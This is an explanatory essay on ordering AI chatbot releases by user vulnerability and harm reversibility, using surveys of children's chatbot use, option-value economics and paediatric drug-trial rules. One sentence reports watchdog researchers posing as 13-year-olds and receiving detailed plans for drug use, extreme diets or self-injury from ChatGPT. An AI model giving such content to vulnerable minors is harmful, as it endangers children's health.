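# Sequencing AI deployment by user vulnerability and reversibility of harm

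## The question of who should get AI products first

Every company that releases an AI product decides, deliberately or by default, who gets it and when. The sequence in which groups of people or areas of use get access is the product's deployment order. Some researchers and policymakers want companies to choose that order deliberately, so that the people a product could harm most easily or most permanently get it later than people who can protect themselves and recover. Most of the debate is about children, but the same question arises for adults in a mental-health crisis, people with dementia, and people who never chose the system, such as a patient whose insurer uses software to decide on care.

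Suppose a company has built a chatbot that speaks aloud, remembers past conversations and will discuss anything from fractions to a divorce. The company could offer it first to adults, teenagers, younger children, schools or clinics. Companies usually choose adults, because they can consent, complain and leave. But an eight-year-old who struggles with reading might gain more from a patient tutor than any adult would. Schools have a teacher in the room, though pupils can hardly refuse to use a product assigned as classwork. Clinics have staff who notice when a patient gets worse, but they also have the patients whom a mistake could harm most.

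A product released for schools or clinics may also be used outside them. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) describes a hypothetical pupil who opens a chatbot for help with a maths problem and, after finishing the exercise, asks why a friend has stopped speaking to them. If the school account also works at home in the evening, a company that meant to release a maths tutor has also given children a chatbot to confide in.

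### Vulnerability, reversibility, detectability and latency

People are vulnerable when their age, health, circumstances or dependence make them more likely to be harmed, or less able to refuse, notice or recover from harm. A ninety-year-old who slips on an icy doorstep, for example, is more likely to break a hip than a student is. According to the World Economic Forum's *How to design safer digital systems for children*, children are vulnerable online because their critical thinking, impulse control and social identity are still developing, and because they have a weaker grasp of persuasive design and of what companies do with data.

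Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and with how much effort or expense a harmed person can recover once exposure stops. If a chatbot gives a pupil the wrong date for a battle, a teacher can easily correct the mistake. Hearing lost to years of loud music, however, does not come back when the music stops. A teenager who spends two years confiding in a chatbot instead of in friends cannot get those years back, and it is much harder to say how much of the missed practice at confiding in friends they could make up later.

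Detectability is the chance that monitoring reveals a harm and traces it to the product within a given time. A family might notice the headaches caused by a boiler leaking carbon monoxide but blame the flu. Similarly, a product's harm is hard to trace when it adds only a few cases of a common complaint. For example, if 2% of adults develop insomnia each year, a company whose new chatbot has 100,000 adult users should expect about 2,000 of them to develop it within a year even if the chatbot has no effect. The standard deviation is about 44, so if the chatbot gave ten more users lasting insomnia, the increase would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

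Latency is the time between exposure and the first visible sign of harm. An afternoon in strong sun can cause a burn by evening and, in some people, skin cancer decades later.

These properties vary separately. Hearing loss develops gradually and is permanent, unlike a broken wrist, which is obvious at once and usually heals. A harm that is slow to appear, hard to trace and permanent is difficult for any deployment order to handle. Suppose the company opens the chatbot to adults in January and plans to admit teenagers in July. This is a staged release, in which access opens in steps and the company decides at each step whether to continue. If a harm takes two years to appear, the company will have no evidence about it in July, however well it monitors the release. The value of waiting, which economists call option value, depends on learning something during the wait.

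Harms to development seem to be close to this difficult case. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, a proposal for outside testing of AI systems, argue that such harms "surface slowly and attribute poorly", so companies under pressure to launch put off looking for them. They add that dependence on a chatbot, or the loss of a skill, builds up over months of use, so a test that scores single answers before release cannot find it. Clinics may not be much better able to detect slow harms. The paper cites a finding that only 9% of the AI tools registered with the US drug and device regulator come with a plan for surveillance after release.

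Parents may not know much about their children's AI use either. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, and their parents, for the country's online-safety regulator. Of the parents whose children had used an AI assistant (a general tool such as ChatGPT), 85% knew about it, compared with only 43% of those whose children had used a companion chatbot (which simulates a continuing personal relationship with its user). Only 11% of the children who had used either kind said that every one they had tried offered a way to report a problem, and 52% were unsure. A company that waits for users like these to complain will therefore receive few complaints.

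### Labels and layers

Research-ethics codes have traditionally listed vulnerable groups, typically children, prisoners and pregnant women, and given extra protection to everyone in them. In a 2009 article, the Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna objected to labelling whole groups this way and proposed that vulnerability comes in layers. On her account, living in a country that restricts reproductive rights adds a layer of vulnerability for a woman, and poverty adds another, but being a woman does not make her vulnerable by itself. Money or education can remove a layer. Layers depend on the relation between a person and their situation, so they can change even if the person does not. In later work, Luna gave priority to layers that create others, such as isolation that leads someone into habits that isolate them further.

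Chatbot users with the same label, such as "minor" or "adult", can have quite different layers of vulnerability. A fifteen-year-old practising French verbs with a chatbot in class is in a different position from the same teenager talking to it at two in the morning after a break-up. A contented adult and an adult in the middle of a psychotic episode also differ in this way. If access were ordered by label, both adults would get the chatbot on the first day, while the fifteen-year-old would have to wait even to use it for French practice.

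The Australian figures fit Luna's account of layered vulnerability better than a simple age cutoff. Herbert and colleagues found that 7% of children without a disability had used a companion chatbot, compared with 17% of those with a diagnosed mental health condition. Among teenagers, the figure was 8% for those who described themselves as straight and 27% for those who were sexually diverse, though the second group numbered only 96. Of the children with a mental health condition, 39% had asked an AI tool for advice about their mental health or wellbeing. In Britain, the charity Internet Matters (2025) reported that more vulnerable children were more likely than their peers to use chatbots, and to use them for company. Opening a companion product to everyone is therefore not a neutral choice, because the people with the most layers of vulnerability are disproportionately represented among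 its users. These findings don't prove that the chatbots hurt anyone.

Williams and Scurrell try to make something measurable of a similar thought. They name five traits that govern how a system's behaviour turns into injury:

- how well the user understands what the system is and where it fails
- how easily the user can stop
- whether the user is still acquiring the skill they hand over to it
- how much damage the user's own decisions can do
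- how likely the system is to displace human company

Each trait rises and falls at different ages, and none disappears at eighteen. On Williams and Scurrell's reading of the research, four of the five are elevated after 65, more than at any other stage of life, while existing protective rules deal almost entirely with children. Their scheme synthesizes earlier literature, and they treat the point about skills as a hypothesis still to be tested. The scheme also sorts people by life stage, so it treats a recently bereaved forty-year-old like any other, whereas Luna would take the bereavement into account.

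Labels are much easier for a company to apply than layers. A label based on age requires only a birth date, while layers require the company to know or guess a good deal about a person's health and circumstances, and even checking age has proved difficult.

### The order that exists now

At present, the deployment order for chatbots is set mostly by age limits in the terms of use. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) set the minimum age for ChatGPT at 13, or at whatever age the user's country requires for consent, and ask users under 18 to get a parent's permission. Thirteen is also the official minimum for the most popular chatbots generally, according to *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from the Youth AI Safety Institute of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media. Herbert and colleagues checked the terms of nine assistants in March 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini,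 Copilot, Meta AI, Snapchat's My AI, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Claude. Only Claude's terms restricted use to adults. Of eleven companion apps, six had the same restriction: Chai, Chub AI, Muah AI, Nomi, Ourdream.ai and Replika.

On paper, then, there is a rough order, with general assistants open from the early teens and many companions for adults only, but actual use looks different. The Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, reported in December 2025 that 64% of US teenagers used AI chatbots. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute reported that 77% of American teenagers said they had used AI in their free time. The two surveys asked different questions, so the 13-point difference does not reflect growth alone. In Britain, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, found that chatbot use was much more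 common among children than among adults, about two-thirds of whom use them.

| Source | Who answered | When | Share who had used AI chatbots or assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US teenagers | September–October 2025 | 64% |
| Herbert and colleagues | Australians aged 10–12 | February–March 2026 | 64% |
| Herbert and colleagues | Australians aged 13–17 | February–March 2026 | 87% |
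| Ofcom | UK children | August–September 2026 | 81%, in the previous six months |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Americans aged 9–12 | published October 2026 | nearly half |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | US teenagers | published October 2026 | 77% |

Sources disagree on which ages the British figure covers. Children of the Digital Age gives 81% for internet users aged 8 to 17, while Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives it for ages 11 to 17 and reports that 35% of the children who use chatbots do so daily. The Australian sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, so its percentages are less reliable than they look.

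In the American survey, use rose steadily with age, from 36% among nine-year-olds to 55% among eleven-year-olds and 73% among thirteen-year-olds. If the age limit of 13 held, use would have stayed near zero through age twelve and then jumped. Some of the younger children may have sat beside a parent or borrowed a parent's account, but the limit still had no visible effect on the figures.

It is harder to establish what children use the products for, because the results depend heavily on what each survey asked. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same autumn survey as Pew's 64%, reports that just over half of US teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and 12% had got emotional support from them. In the British survey, 53% of child users named schoolwork and 9% named company or someone to talk to. The Australian researchers asked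 about a longer list of personal uses, including advice on health and on what to do in a situation, and half of the children who had used a general assistant had used it for at least one of them. Children are therefore already using products open to thirteen-year-olds for the intimate purposes that an age limit on companion apps would delay.

Children began using generative AI before the products had versions for them. In 2023, Ofcom's *Gen Z driving early adoption of Gen AI* reported that 79% of British teenagers online and 40% of children aged 7 to 12 used generative AI tools. In 2025, Internet Matters still described the long-term effects on children's development as unknown. That same year, researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and questioned ChatGPT. In the Associated Press article *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*,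 Ortutay (2026) reported that it usually warned them about the risks but then gave detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury.

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT opened to the public. The teenage version has study tools and tighter limits on talk of suicide, self-harm and romance. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places anyone its system judges to be under 18 in this version. OpenAI had already added parental controls and age prediction, and it may have tested earlier versions with young users in mind. But until the teenage version launched, children had been using the general product. Williams and Scurrell, writing about such systems in general, say their makers evaluate them against an imagined, cognitively typical adult. Herbert and colleagues estimate that some 1.9 million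 children in Australia alone may have used an AI assistant before the teenage version existed.

### Five answers

A company or government that wanted a better order than this one could choose among five proposals. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) proposes that companies show a companion chatbot is safe before selling it, and that chatbots already on sale be taken off the market until their makers fix them. A second proposal is to give children access without delay. Its supporters argue that excluding children denies them the benefits and prevents anyone from learning how the product affects them. A third is to release a version for children at the same time as the adult one, with limits and features suited to their age. A fourth is to release products widely and correct them quickly. Its supporters argue that real use exposes faults that laboratory tests would miss, and that companies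 can change software overnight. The fifth is to order releases by use instead of by user, so that homework help might open to everyone early and simulated friendship late, regardless of age.

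## Why permanent or slow-to-appear harm can justify waiting

Whether children's access to AI should wait for evidence is partly a question in decision theory, and economists worked out the basic argument in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied projects whose environmental costs are not yet known. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein retells their example in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). The authorities can keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. If they keep it this year, they can still log it next year, but once they log it, anything they learn about its value comes too late to save it. Logging can therefore be a mistake even when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Arrow and Fisher concluded that decision-makers should mark down the benefits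 of logging to "reflect the loss of options it entails". The economist Claude Henry also published much the same result in 1974 and called it the irreversibility effect.

Fisher later generalised the argument to any decision in which the costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one choice is irreversible. For children's use of chatbots, the condition most in doubt is that time will reduce the uncertainty.

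### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot would bring children a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 10% chance of being harmful. Adults get it in period one, and by the end of that period their use reveals whether it is harmful. The company can give it to children immediately or wait until period two.

In the first case, the harm is 60 and ends when the company withdraws the product. If the company launches to children now, there is a 90% chance that the product is safe and they get a benefit of 20. If it is harmful, they get a benefit of 10, suffer the harm of 60, and lose access in period two. Launching now is therefore worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 60) = 13. If the company waits, children get 10 when the product is safe and nothing when it is harmful. Waiting is worth only 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the company should launch now.

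Now suppose the harm is permanent and amounts to 120, however soon the company withdraws the product. Launching now is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 120) = 7. Waiting is still worth 9, because no child ever uses the harmful version. A company that checked only whether launching had a positive expected value would go ahead and give up the difference of 2, which is the option value.

Permanence affects this calculation only by raising the harm from 60 to 120. Sunstein similarly says that irreversibility often amplifies environmental harm. He notes that losing a wisdom tooth is also irreversible, but doesn't require a special principle to prevent it.

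The 9 comes entirely from learning. A company that waited and learned nothing would reach period two with the same 10% risk and only one period of benefit left. Launching then would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (10 − 120) = −2, so it would do better not to launch. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves the general version. Let L be the value of launching in period two and N the value of not launching, both uncertain today. Someone who learns the facts before choosing can expect E[max(L, N)], the average value of the better option in each case. This is at least as high as max(E[L], E[N]), the value of the option that is better on average, which is the most they can expect without learning. In the example the two quantities are 9 and 0. If no information is coming, they are equal and there is no reason to wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option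 value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the same warning about cases where waiting will not reduce ignorance.

### When adults do not reveal the harm

So far we have assumed that adult use is certain to reveal the harm. Suppose instead that monitoring detects a permanent harm only with probability d, whether in adults before the children's launch or in children after it, and that it never raises a false alarm.

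Launching now is then worth 8 − d. This value falls as monitoring improves because the children have already suffered the harm by the time the company finds it, so withdrawal only removes the second period's benefit. (Withdrawal would do more good if new children were still joining.) Waiting and then launching unless monitoring finds something is worth 9 − 11(1 − d), because there is a 10% chance of harm, and missing it means a net loss of 110. The company can also drop the launch after waiting, which is worth 0.

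| Chance that monitoring finds the harm | Launch now | Wait, then launch if nothing turns up |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 9 |
| 90% | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 83.3% (5/6) | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 7.9 | −0.9, so better to drop the launch |

Waiting is better only if d, the chance that monitoring detects a harmful product, exceeds 5/6. Waiting gives up one period of benefit, worth 10. It prevents expected harm of 0.1 × d × 120 = 12d, where 0.1 is the chance that the product is harmful and 120 is the size of the permanent harm. If that harm were 150 instead, the threshold would fall to 2/3.

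Some harms may not occur in adults at all, so the value of d depends on more than the quality of the monitoring. An adult who learned to write at school loses little by letting a chatbot draft letters, but a twelve-year-old who lets it draft every essay might never learn to write. A company could watch adults closely for ten years and see no sign of this harm. For such harms, d is close to zero, and the company learns very little about children by deploying to adults first.

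Launching to children can still be unsafe. If the chance of harm is 20% instead of 10%, and monitoring detects it one time in ten, launching now is worth about −4 and launching after a wait about −12. Both values are negative, so the company should keep children out until it has a better way to detect harm.

One such way is a small trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms decide when to adopt AI, adds a limited pilot to the usual choice between waiting and full deployment. For a small cost, a firm learns things about its own circumstances that it would not learn by waiting. Similarly, a supervised trial with a few hundred children would reveal things that adult use cannot, while exposing far fewer children than full deployment would. It would still put those few hundred at risk, and drug regulators have long had to decide when that is acceptable.

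The same paper cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that a sequence of decisions is not automatically an option. An option requires a credible right to act later, a limit on the losses in the meantime, and a real decision at the end. A company that has already promised schools a July launch is only delaying, because nothing it learns by June will change what it does. Similarly, if children ignore an age limit and use the adult version anyway, the company has not kept open the choice of whether to expose them.

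Waiting can also be worthwhile without any new information if the company spends the time making the product safer. In the example, though, the improvement would have to be large. If monitoring could find nothing, launching now would be worth 8, and launching a repaired product in period two would be worth more only if the repairs cut the chance of harm from 10% to below 1.7%.

### Learning from use and learning from time

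Economists who model AI adoption disagree about how fast it should happen, partly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society learns about the risks over time, adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that in their model this knowledge arrives with time whether or not anyone uses the technology, which he calls lab learning. In his own model, people can discover a harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

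If people can learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it, a launch can be worthwhile even when its immediate expected value is negative. Suppose the technology has a benefit of 10 per period and a 20% chance of causing a reversible harm of 60. The first period has an expected value of 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2. But if everyone adopts the technology and no harm appears, the second period is known to be safe, which adds an expected 0.8 × 10 = 8. Ignoring discounting, the launch has a total expected value of 6. When adoption is irreversible, the result in Gans's model depends on the planner's initial beliefs. A planner who expected the technology to be worthwhile should slow adoption, while one who expected the opposite may have reason to try a little of it, provided the results could change their mind.

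When a company releases AI to adults first, it learns from them through use. For children, though, the evidence is like a laboratory result, because no children were involved in producing it. Gans says laboratory findings carry over well when the process under study works the same way outside the laboratory, as it often does for drugs and building materials, and less well when the technology interacts with human behaviour. Much the same worry applies to carrying adult findings over to children.

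His irreversible case also differs from the one that matters most here. In his model, society cannot stop using the technology, so the damage goes on. A chatbot company can switch its product off for everyone overnight, but that mainly protects people who have not started using it and does not undo permanent harm to those who have.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, put both kinds of learning into one model. A firm decides how far to spread a technology that it cannot later scale back. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society if things go well or lose less if they go badly. The regulator caps the technology's spread at each date and revises the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that the best cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. This cap gives society the best worst-case result, and when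 there are finitely many possible levels of spread, it is the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway. However, the model measures spread by a single number, so it does not cover which people should get the technology first.

They also remark briefly that releasing a technology widely for a short time and releasing it to a few people for a long time may together provide less evidence than releasing it widely for a long time, for instance when a side effect takes time to appear. Suppose a product harms one user in 10,000, five years after they start using it. Watching a thousand users for ten years would probably reveal no cases, and watching a million for a month would reveal none. Watching a million for ten years would reveal about a hundred.

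### How little a clean record can prove

A product may be unsafe even if a company sees no harm in its first group of users. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate quickly how common the harm could still be. If none of n people suffers a certain event, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n.

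If 1,000 people use a chatbot for a year and none of them goes to hospital with a psychotic episode, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Herbert and colleagues estimate that 1.9 million Australian children may have used an AI assistant. A rate of 0.3% among them would mean 5,700 cases. To lower that upper limit to one in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 users for a year without a case.

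Even that is optimistic for most of the harms people worry about. The rule applies only to events that observers would recognise, and only to the kind of people observed and the length of time they were observed. A year without cases among adults does not put an upper bound on the risk to children, or on the risk in year five. The rule also does not help with common complaints such as insomnia or loneliness, because the count would never be zero.

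Slow-to-appear harm causes a separate problem for staged releases, because many people can be using the product before anyone sees the harm. Suppose the company opens a new stage every six months and the harm takes five years to appear. By then, the company will have opened ten stages and held ten reviews without finding this harm. If the first stage has 1,000 users and each later stage doubles the total, the product will have 512,000 users, and only the original 1,000, about 0.2% of them, will have used it long enough for the harm to appear. If the harm eventually affects one user in 1,000, the company should expect to see one case at that point, with a 37% chance of seeing none, and about 511 more later among the other users.

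One remedy is to space the stages at least as far apart as the latency, but this also delays the benefits. A ten-year-old who waits five years for the results is fifteen when they arrive, and has missed the product for the rest of childhood. In the worked example, waiting two periods would lose 20 in benefit, more than the 12 of expected harm that perfect monitoring could prevent. But the example assumes a fixed group of children. In reality, new children reach the age of first use every year, so a longer wait spares more of them and prevents more harm.

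A company could also look for early signs, such as heavy use late at night or less time with friends. These signs can shorten the wait if they predict the later harm. To find out whether they do, the company would have to follow some users for the full five years at least once.

### When waiting is also irreversible

Sunstein accepts the option value argument but objects to applying it to only one side of a decision. He notes that in one sense every loss is permanent, because time runs in one direction. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. In his more serious example, climate policy, cutting the use of fossil fuels may increase reliance on nuclear power, which carries irreversible risks of its own, and firms can't recover the money they spend on new equipment, even if it turns out to be unnecessary. He quotes Fisher's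 admission that, in the abstract, it is unclear whether uncertainty about the climate calls for investing sooner or later.

The objection also applies to children. A seven-year-old who cannot get help with reading this year may fall behind in every subject that depends on reading, and tutoring at nine may not repair all of that. In the worked example, waiting beats launching by only 2 even with perfect monitoring, so if the delay did children lasting damage worth more than 2 on average, the company should launch now. The company would need evidence to estimate how much children lose by waiting and how often chatbots do them permanent harm.

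One reply is that the company can reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to deploy. It can end a wait whenever reassuring evidence arrives, but it cannot undo an exposure. This reply works well for the group as a whole but less well for the seven-year-old, who cannot get the year of waiting back. It is strongest when users have an alternative. A child waiting for an AI tutor may have a teacher or parent who can help, and then loses only the difference between their help and the tutor's. A child with nobody to help loses the full benefit.

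Sunstein still supports precaution when the likelihood and size of the losses on each side justify it. For climate change, he judges that the permanent losses from warming justify the permanent costs of cutting emissions. Kaivanto, in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies similar reasoning to AI. He argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible because both require a regulator to count all the losses from wrongly blocking a useful innovation. On this view, a regulator who makes children wait needs to estimate what they lose by waiting, as well as list the possible harms.

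Another difficulty with the example is that it measures a child's improved reading and a child's lost friendships on one scale and subtracts one from the other. Sunstein describes a second way of understanding irreversible harm, in which what people lose is different in kind from anything they might get in exchange. He says people who mourn an extinct species do not think of it as a lost sum of money. Many parents would presumably say the same of their child's first close friendships, and would object to a calculation in which enough good maths lessons could make up for losing them. Sunstein adds that this view does not favour any particular policy. It does make an order of access harder to justify by adding up benefits and subtracting harms.

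### Collingridge's dilemma

The option value argument also works only if the company or the regulator can still act once the evidence arrives. In 1980 the British historian of science David Collingridge gave a reason to doubt this. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, in his words, "control has become costly and slow". He gave the example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen the air pollution.

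*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this happens because an early technology is still changing, and its effects become visible only as people build it into products, spread it widely and reorganise their lives around it. Some of a chatbot's effects on children are probably like this. A trial with thirty pupils can show whether a chatbot helps them learn fractions, but not what happens to homework when every pupil in the country has one, or to friendships when most of a class confides in one. Gans gives a similar example, in which generative AI makes assessment harder and discourages students at first but later gives them new and more personal ways to learn. A short or small study could detect the discouragement but miss the later benefits.

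Waiting to give children a product until adults have used it has two drawbacks. Adult use may never reveal effects that depend on whole schools or groups of friends, so regulators may learn less from the wait than they expect. Meanwhile, the product becomes harder to keep away from children as parents come to rely on it, publishers design textbooks around it and schools sign contracts for it. If a regulator finds in the fifth year that children shouldn't use the product, it may already be in every classroom.

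Collingridge's answer was to put less effort into forecasting and more into keeping decisions easy to correct. For a school, that could mean one-year contracts, teachers who can still run a lesson without the software, and a way for pupils to keep their work if the product goes. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, recommends "experimental governance", in which regulators, companies and the people affected work together from the start and keep learning as the technology spreads. The cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose serves a similar purpose by keeping deployment small enough for a regulator to stop while stopping is still useful. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* goes further and argues that Collingridge's problem is not a dilemma, and that it is therefore possible to do justice to both sides.

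Releasing a technology to one group before another can also ease the problem Collingridge described. He was writing about a technology as a whole, which is unfamiliar and easy to change at first, then becomes familiar and entrenched. If only adults use a chatbot for several years, it can become familiar to them while remaining easy to withhold from children. How much this helps depends on how well the company can keep children off the product, and on how well its effects on adults predict its effects on children.

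## How drug rules decide when children enter trials

The rules on when children may enter drug trials grew partly out of two disasters. In 1937 the American company S. E. Massengill began selling sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a sweet liquid made with diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had not tested the mixture for safety because no law required it to. More than 100 people died, about a third of them children. The next year Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it.

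Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It did no obvious harm to most adults, though some suffered nerve damage. But it also damaged embryos, and some 10,000 babies were born with missing or shortened limbs or other defects. In 1962 the US Congress responded by requiring proof that a drug works and by tightening control over trials. In the terms of the worked example above, d was close to zero, because no one could have learned what thalidomide did to embryos by watching the adults who took it.

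These laws made drugs safer, but companies mostly met them with trials in adults. In the 1960s the American paediatrician Harry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans", because so many labels warned that the drug was untested in them. Doctors prescribed the drugs anyway and estimated the dose. The FDA says in its draft guidance *Pediatric Drug Development Under the Pediatric Research Equity Act* (2023) that a child may get the wrong dose or a side effect that adults don't have, or that a doctor may choose a less effective drug because more is known about it. The rules written since the 1960s try to protect children in research and also to stop companies from leaving them out.

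### When studies in children begin

The main international guideline on when children enter trials is E11, which American, European and Japanese regulators agreed on through a joint body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The US version is the FDA's *E11 Clinical Investigation of Medicinal Products in the Pediatric Population* (2000). E11 builds on the usual sequence of adult trials. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 tests whether it works in a larger group. When children join depends mostly on the disease.

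If a disease affects only or mainly children, companies do nearly all the research in children. Adults usually provide the first safety data, except when testing a drug in them would reveal little about its effects in children. One example is surfactant, which helps premature babies' lungs stay open.

If a disease is serious, affects adults too and has few or no treatments, studies in children should start early, once there are initial safety data and reasonable evidence of benefit. The company should include the results when it applies for approval, or explain in detail why it has none. Some studies of cancer drugs in children have begun while the adult trials were still in phase 1 or 2.

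For other conditions, studies in children usually wait until phase 2 or 3. If there is a safety concern, they may wait until adults have used the drug for some time after it goes on sale. The guideline's reason is that companies abandon many new drugs during phases 1 and 2, because they don't work or have unacceptable side effects. Suppose companies drop seven of ten candidates at this stage, and each study in children enrols 100. Starting children at the same time as adults would expose 700 of them to drugs that never go on sale. Studies should still begin early if the drug would be a major advance for children, even when the condition isn't serious.

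The order therefore depends on need as well as vulnerability. E11 lists nine factors for planning research in children, including how common the disease is and what other treatments exist. The main one is whether the drug could be an important advance against a serious disease. Similar reasoning would bring forward trials of an AI tutor for children who cannot read and have nobody to teach them, but not trials of a companion chatbot for children who already have plenty of friends.

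E11 also warns that a drug that disturbs growth or development may cause harm that appears only at a later stage of maturation. Researchers may therefore need to follow children for years, sometimes after treatment has ended, to find effects on their bones, behaviour, thinking, sexual development or immune system. The FDA's 2023 draft adds that some effects can be measured only once a child reaches a certain age. A drug given to a baby might impair reading, for instance, but researchers could not test for that until the child was old enough to read.

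The FDA recommends that researchers generally study newborns at the same time as older children, rather than last, unless the newborn study depends on results from the older group. Uncertainty about a drug's effects on a newborn's developing brain is generally not a good enough reason to delay the research. Doctors will often use the drug in newborns anyway, and without a study they will know little about the dose or the risks.

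Regulators also allow sales before the long-term results are available. E11 says that data on children are normally limited when a drug is approved, and it relies on surveillance and follow-up studies afterwards. Some of the evidence about slow-to-appear harms therefore comes from the first children to take an approved drug.

### What a review board may approve

In the United States, an institutional review board, a committee that oversees research on people, must approve a drug trial before it can enrol children. The eCFR's *Additional Safeguards for Children in Clinical Investigations* (2001) sets out four routes to approval.

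| Section | Risk to the child | What else must be true | Parents' permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.51 | No more than minimal | No further test of benefit | One parent may be enough |
| 50.52 | More than minimal, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as with the alternatives | One parent may be enough |
| 50.53 | A minor increase over minimal, with no prospect of direct benefit | The study is likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's own condition, through experiences like those the condition already involves | Normally both parents |
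| 50.54 | Any study that does not fit the other three | It addresses a serious problem affecting children, and the head of the FDA allows it after consulting experts and the public | Normally both parents |

Risk is minimal if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or a routine check-up. The FDA's *Ethical Considerations for Clinical Investigations of Medical Products Involving Children* (2022) gives a single blood test, a chest X-ray and a survey as examples. Collecting urine through a catheter might be a minor increase over minimal risk, while taking a piece of a child's liver purely for research is generally more than a minor increase. An experimental drug is unlikely to count as minimal risk, though some experimental devices may.

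The 2022 guidance includes reversibility in both lower risk categories. A board deciding whether a risk is minimal should consider how long the exposure lasts, the kind of risk and whether the harm can be reversed. The standard is stricter for a minor increase over minimal risk, where any harm should be "transient and reversible" and the chance of severe harm should be extremely small or zero.

That limit protects children who do not stand to benefit from the procedure. When the child may benefit, the regulation sets no fixed ceiling on risk but requires that the risk be weighed against the benefit. A child with leukaemia may receive an experimental drug that could permanently damage the heart, if the chance of a cure justifies the risk and no available treatment offers a better balance. In the worked example, permanence simply made the harm larger. The drug rules treat permanence the same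 way when the child who bears the risk may also benefit, but they do not let researchers accept a child's permanent injury in exchange for knowledge that helps other children, except possibly through the special referral under section 50.54.

The guidance was still a draft in April 2026, and the FDA's *OCMO Guidance Agenda* listed it among documents the agency hoped to publish later, not among that year's priorities. The regulation is in force but doesn't define a "minor increase". In its 2023 comments on the draft, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the US health department, agreed that the harms should be transient and reversible but noted that boards had reached different decisions about the same research. In one case from 2008, they disagreed about whether healthy children could take a drug to stimulate their bone marrow before donating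 it to a sick sibling.

A board must also judge each part of a study separately, so it cannot use a benefit from one part to justify the risk of another. This matters most for children who receive a placebo. In 2001 the FDA suggested that these children benefit from the extra monitoring and care in a trial. In its final rule (Federal Register, 2013), the agency agreed with its ethics advisers that a placebo offers no direct benefit. The risk to those children can therefore be no more than a minor increase over minimal risk, even if the trial withholds a treatment known to work.

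This approach would require separate judgements for each part of a chatbot that combines a reading tutor with a simulated friend. The tutor might offer a struggling reader a direct benefit that justifies some risk, but that benefit could not justify adding the friend. Neither could a free tablet or regular visits from a kind researcher.

It would be harder to decide whether talking to the simulated friend is a minimal risk. If most teenagers already use chatbots, a board might conclude that the risks are part of daily life, and careless release to children would then become a reason to permit more of it. The FDA's draft offers some protection because its standard is the lives of "normal, average, healthy children living in safe environments", but a board would still have to decide whether an environment full of untested chatbots is safe.

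### Permission, assent and necessity

Children usually cannot give legal consent, so researchers need permission from a parent or guardian. They must also ask for the child's agreement, known as assent, if the board decides that the children are capable of giving it. In deciding this, the board must consider the children's age, maturity and state of mind. The FDA's draft says children are often capable from about age seven, though SACHRP wanted the FDA to make clear that this is not a fixed threshold. A child's silence does not count as assent.

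A board can allow a trial to go ahead without a child's assent if the treatment may bring an important health benefit that the child cannot get elsewhere. If a study poses more than minimal risk to children in state care and offers them no direct benefit, each of them must have an independent advocate, and the study must either concern their status as wards or take place in a setting where most of the children taking part are not wards.

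For ChatGPT, a line in the terms of use about a parent's permission stands in for all of this.

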